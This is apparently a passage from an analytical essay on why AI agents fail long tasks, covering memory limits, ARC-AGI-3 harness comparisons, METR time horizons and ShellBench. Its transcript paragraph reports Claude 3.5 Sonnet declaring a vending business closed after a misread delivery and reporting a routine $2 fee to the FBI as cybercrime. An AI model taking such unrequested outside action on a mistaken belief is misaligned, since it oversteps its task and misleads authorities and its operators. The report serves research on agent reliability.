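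| Model | Sales stop (day) | Window full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.17. Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns.

The correlation is weak evidence for this because it depends almost entirely on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises to about 0.81 for the other eight models. Even that wouldn't show that a full window causes breakdowns, since a model that uses fewer messages per day fills its window later and may also differ in other ways.

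The timing of failures is also a better test of whether long inputs confuse a model than of whether lost information harms it. If long inputs confuse a model, its performance should start to decline while the window is filling. Lost information can do harm only after the window is full, when the agent needs something it has lost. An agent whose window fills on day 51 could forget a supplier's address on day 80 and run out of stock on day 102. Sonnet's results are therefore compatible with lost information as a cause of failure. The clearest exceptions are Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which on average stopped making sales long before anything had dropped out of their windows.

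A second experiment varied only the memory budget, giving GPT-4o mini a window of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agent did worse with larger windows. This suggests that lost information was not the main problem, but the evidence is weak because each setting had only five runs, with very uneven results. Larger windows also kept more of the agent's own confused messages in view, which the results of Sinha and colleagues suggest can do harm.

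The transcripts show more directly what went wrong. A supplier's email would give an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent would tell its assistant to restock the machine. The goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. The agent only had to wait, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and made no valid ones for about 1,300 messages.

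Lost information doesn't explain how these failures began, because the delivery email was recent. The agent drew a wrong conclusion from it and based its later messages on that conclusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar failure more than 800 messages after giving up, when it noticed that a delivery email was dated later than its attempt to restock. The agents also didn't make good use of the memory they had. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read any of them.

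All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results say little about how often current agents break down in this way.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it needs what it learned in its early moves for the rest of the game. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people.

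OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the context exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

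ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% as the best score in the Standard harness and 99.9% as the best in the other. The model had a different reasoning setting in each of those runs, but the gap is just as striking when the setting is the same:

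| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights and the games were the same in both columns. Astra learned the rules and planned a solution in the other harness, so its failures in the Standard harness can't mean that it was unable to do either. Much of the difference probably came from what each harness carried from one request to the next.

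This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the harnesses differ in several ways. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports how much of the gain came from retained reasoning and how much from compaction. OpenAI also trains its models to work with both, so the Standard harness is unfamiliar to them as well as limiting what they can remember. Retained reasoning also saves computation, since the model doesn't have to repeat it. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The Standard harness also lets the model keep notes, so a low score may reflect poor choices about what to write down rather than too little room.

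In the last row of the table, reasoning effort was set to "none", so there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, but the gap was still 61.5 percentage points. If that setting does switch reasoning off, most of the gap in that row must come from something else in the harness.

A cleaner experiment would use one harness and delete only the passages that record a game's rules. A control condition would delete the same amount of other text. If deleting the rules passages lowered the score much more, the lost information would be the likely cause.

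Harnesses can also change results for reasons that have little to do with memory. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday tasks with emails, calendars and spreadsheets, tested models in several harnesses that differ in the tools and data they offer. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but worse in Claude Code. The model usually mattered more than the harness, though the harness made more difference for stronger models than for weaker ones. Chen and colleagues list separating the effects of model and harness on long tasks among the most important open problems in the field.

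### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measurements of how well agents handle long tasks come from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually runs an agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

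A horizon of two hours measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task.

The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much memory it requires. A mathematician may spend a week proving a one-line statement, while a five-minute change to a contract may depend on a remark someone made a year earlier. In the Tower of Hanoi, each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves but adds less than two bits to the memory needed to store the position. METR's tasks are also self-contained by design, so they leave out the earlier conversations and familiarity with a project that most real work draws on. Some do require memory within the task, and METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where new problems make sense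 only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

The latest values come from a November 2026 update, made because the earlier set of tasks had become too easy. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable, and measurements below 16 hours were also very uncertain. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

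*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new measurements. These include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The most recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The same report puts the time horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier estimated 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023.

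METR's results also provide a test of the error formula, if human time is roughly proportional to the number of steps. The formula predicts that the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11.

Repeated runs support the same conclusion. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In six runs of each task lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, it would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64.

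OpenAI's internal figures show a similar pattern for real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks twice as long, the formula predicts 21%, but agents completed 35%. Results also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing software for running models.

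Random slips at a constant rate therefore explain only part of these failures. Agents also fail some tasks nearly every time, while almost never failing others of the same length. These figures don't show whether the agents lacked information, a good plan or a particular skill.

### Whether memory is the main obstacle

The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best evidence that memory holds back current agents. With Astra at its highest reasoning setting, switching from the Standard harness to another raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Within the Standard harness, increasing reasoning from the low setting to the highest raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%, still far below the 96.7% that Astra reached in the other harness with reasoning effort set to "none". The experiments in which Guo and Guo supplied the task state suggest the same for older and smaller models. A comparison with people also supports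 this view. METR compares the people who attempt its tasks to new hires, who know much less about a project than an experienced colleague. An agent that starts each session without its predecessors' experience is always in this position, and a more capable model would not change that.

The strongest models are very good at finding information in a long context. The software developer Simon Willison reports that on an OpenAI test that hides eight passages in a long text, Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million. A lack of space in the context is therefore less plausible as the main obstacle. But the model is told what to look for in this test, so the scores don't show that an agent will notice when an old fact matters. In one ShellBench task, agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5% of the time, which random slips are unlikely to explain.

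Others consider reliability the main problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known graph requires success only half the time, so it doesn't show whether anyone can depend on an agent. ShellBench supports this concern. It ran each task three times under identical conditions, and even Astra, the best model, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half the tasks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an agent would need a 79% chance per attempt to pass all three runs half the time. But as METR's results show, an agent may fail some tasks every time, and occasional slips would not explain those failures.

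Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much harder for agents than benchmarks suggest. On tasks inside AI companies, agents reach 80% success only on work that takes people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80% success rate on tasks of about four hours in early 2026. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Part of it may come from how researchers estimate task length, since an expert in a field can be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR tests. Missing background knowledge could explain another part, in which case the same figures would be evidence that limited memory holds agents back.

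The case for planning used to rest on tasks where agents had all the information and still failed. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, gave models everything they needed to plan a trip within certain limits, such as a budget. OpenAI's o1, the best reasoning model at the time, produced an acceptable plan in 15.6% of cases. To find out why models failed, the researchers removed a part $x_i$ of the prompt and measured how much less likely each later part $y_j$ of the plan became:

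$$S_{i,j} = P(y_j \mid X, Y_{1:j-1}) - P(y_j \mid \hat X_i, Y_{1:j-1}).$$

Here $X$ is the full prompt, $\hat X_i$ is the prompt without that part, and $Y_{1:j-1}$ is the plan so far. The rules the plan had to obey had little influence, scoring below 25 on a scale up to 100. The goal's influence declined as the plan went on, and longer plans missed the goal more often.

Xie and colleagues interpret the request's declining influence as a sign that models lose sight of the goal, but its influence would decline even in a perfect planner. The score compares the two prompts after the same earlier steps, and those steps already reflect the goal. If a plan has booked a flight to Rome, a hotel in Rome is the obvious next step even for a model that can no longer see the request. If the models did lose sight of the goal, that would be as much a failure to use the context as a failure to plan.

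More recent evidence concerns judgment. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The first result may be partly because the models knew little about METR's needs, but missing information is less able to explain the second, since a model can read the argument it has to rate. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's account of its internal tasks also mentions weaknesses in research judgment and planning experiments.

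The main obstacle seems to differ between these tasks. It was memory in games where the agent had to build on what it had learned, and accuracy in long sums. Neither better memory nor better accuracy would obviously help an agent that can't tell a useful experiment from a useless one.

Testing one fix at a time can also miss an obstacle when an agent has two. Suppose the agent with the 400 records has forgotten the date format and chosen a tool that can't handle it. Reminding it of the format doesn't help, and neither does giving it a better tool alone, so a researcher who ran either test could conclude that the missing piece didn't matter. To catch such cases, researchers would have to test all eight combinations of supplying or withholding the task state, the plan and a check on each step, using the same set of tasks.
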